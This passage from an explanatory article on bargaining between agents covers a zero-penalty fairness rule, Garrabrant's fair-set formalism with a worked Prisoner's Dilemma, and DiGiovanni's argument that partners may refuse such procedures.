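When the penalty is zero, each agent gets what its partner thinks is fair for it. A commenter proposed this as a separate rule. If agent 1's norm gives (*x*₁, *x*₂) and agent 2's gives (*y*₁, *y*₂), the outcome is (*y*₁, *x*₂). As long as each norm favours the agent that holds it, this outcome is a double concession, which pays (40, 40) when two agents divide 100 and (2, 1) in the running example.

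A double concession and the commenter's rule both leave 20 units unclaimed, so an observer who saw only the payoffs couldn't tell which had happened. In a double concession, the units are lost by accident because both agents give up their norms. Under the commenter's rule, both agents keep their norms and limit what the other can take, deliberately accepting the loss to make exaggeration unprofitable.

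The rule fails if the agents adopt each other's norms before applying it. Agent 1 then thinks agent 2 should get 60, and agent 2 thinks agent 1 should get 60, so the rule assigns 120 units when there are only 100. The commenter also described the rule geometrically, as choosing the best point where neither side gets more than it would under either norm. This version still gives (40, 40), so a developer would have to specify which version its agent uses.

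Other commenters objected that the rule gives an agent no reason to treat its partner well. An agent's idea of fairness affects only what its partner gets, so the agent can demand more without lowering its own payoff, and can use this as a threat. In the first row of the table, agent 2's exaggeration reduces agent 1's payoff by 10 units, while agent 2 still gets 40. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents that put their own payoff first but, when it is unaffected, prefer their partner to get less. Even a tiny penalty for exaggerating restrains pirates, because it reduces their own payoff.

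A defender replied that every system is open to such threats. Even if the parties picked one of themselves at random to dictate terms, each could still promise to be kinder if chosen, in return for the same promise. Another participant observed that the rule is Yudkowsky's proposal with the penalty set to zero, which is best for two agents that honestly disagree. The commenter who raised the problem of pirates agreed that highly capable agents with full access to each other's decision procedures would reduce their penalties towards zero, but agents with less trust in each other would need larger ones.

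Each agent could also try to recover the unclaimed units by offering to move its idea of fairness towards the middle if the other does the same. But the commenter who proposed the rule acknowledged that this bargaining would give them another chance to make threats.

### Fair sets

*Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (2017), by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, formalizes these ideas. Each player has a fair set, which contains every outcome in which it does not feel exploited. The procedure selects an outcome on the Pareto frontier of the intersection of all players' fair sets.

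Whatever the other players do, the owner of a fair set must have some response that it considers fair, and these responses must not change abruptly when the others' behaviour changes slightly. Garrabrant uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist, to show that such sets always overlap.

One of his examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*. Their payoffs are *U*₁ = 2*q* − *p* and *U*₂ = 2*p* − *q*, so full cooperation gives (1, 1). Each thinks that it should cooperate only 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and its partner 0.8. Each also applies a penalty of 0.1, so player 1 accepts an outcome only if

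0.8 − *U*₂ ≥ 0.1 × (1.1 − *U*₁).

In terms of the players' actions, this means *p* is at most (40*q* + 23)/70, and player 2's condition is the same with *p* and *q* swapped. The best outcome that satisfies both conditions is *p* = *q* = 23/30, where each player gets about 0.77. Without the penalty, each would get 0.8.

*Cooperative Oracles: Introduction* describes the appeal of this approach as turning fair division from a group task into an individual one. Players can specify their fair sets without first agreeing on a common standard. The sets are guaranteed to overlap, but the outcome may still be bad. In the running example, if player 1 considers it fair only to choose B and player 2 considers it fair only to choose S, both sets meet the condition, but they overlap only at the mismatch, where both players get nothing. The players in this model also randomise separately, so they can't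 reach (2, 1), which requires a shared lottery.

A completely accommodating player can also leave the procedure with no basis for choosing an outcome. In another of Garrabrant's examples, player 1 objects only if its partner gets more than it does, while player 2 considers any outcome fair as long as player 2 itself cooperates. Both therefore accept as fair every outcome in which player 2 cooperates, from (1, 1) to (2, −1), but moving along this range helps one player only by hurting the other.

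### When the partner won't take part

These proposals deter unfair claims only if the partner responds to the incentives they create. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni questions whether the partner will respond this way. An agent that commits to a fair policy ignores its partner's demands to avoid exploitation, and the partner may ignore the agent's policy for the same reason. If both commit before learning what the other has done, they are playing Chicken again.

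DiGiovanni accepts that Yudkowsky's descending lists avoid a breakdown without rewarding larger demands, provided that both sides agree to use them. But an agent may prefer not to. In the division of 100, an agent whose norm gives it 60 gets 37.8 under the procedure with a penalty of 0.1. If it gets nothing when negotiation fails, it would do better to refuse the procedure and insist on 60 whenever it thinks its partner will give way more than 63 percent of the time. It is more likely to think so if its partner has a reputation for flexibility.

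Joining the procedure may also encourage the other side to demand more, because it no longer has to fear a breakdown. The other side could promise to make the same demand whether or not its partner joins. According to DiGiovanni, such a promise may be harder to verify than other commitments, because the partner would need evidence of what the other side would have demanded had the partner not joined.
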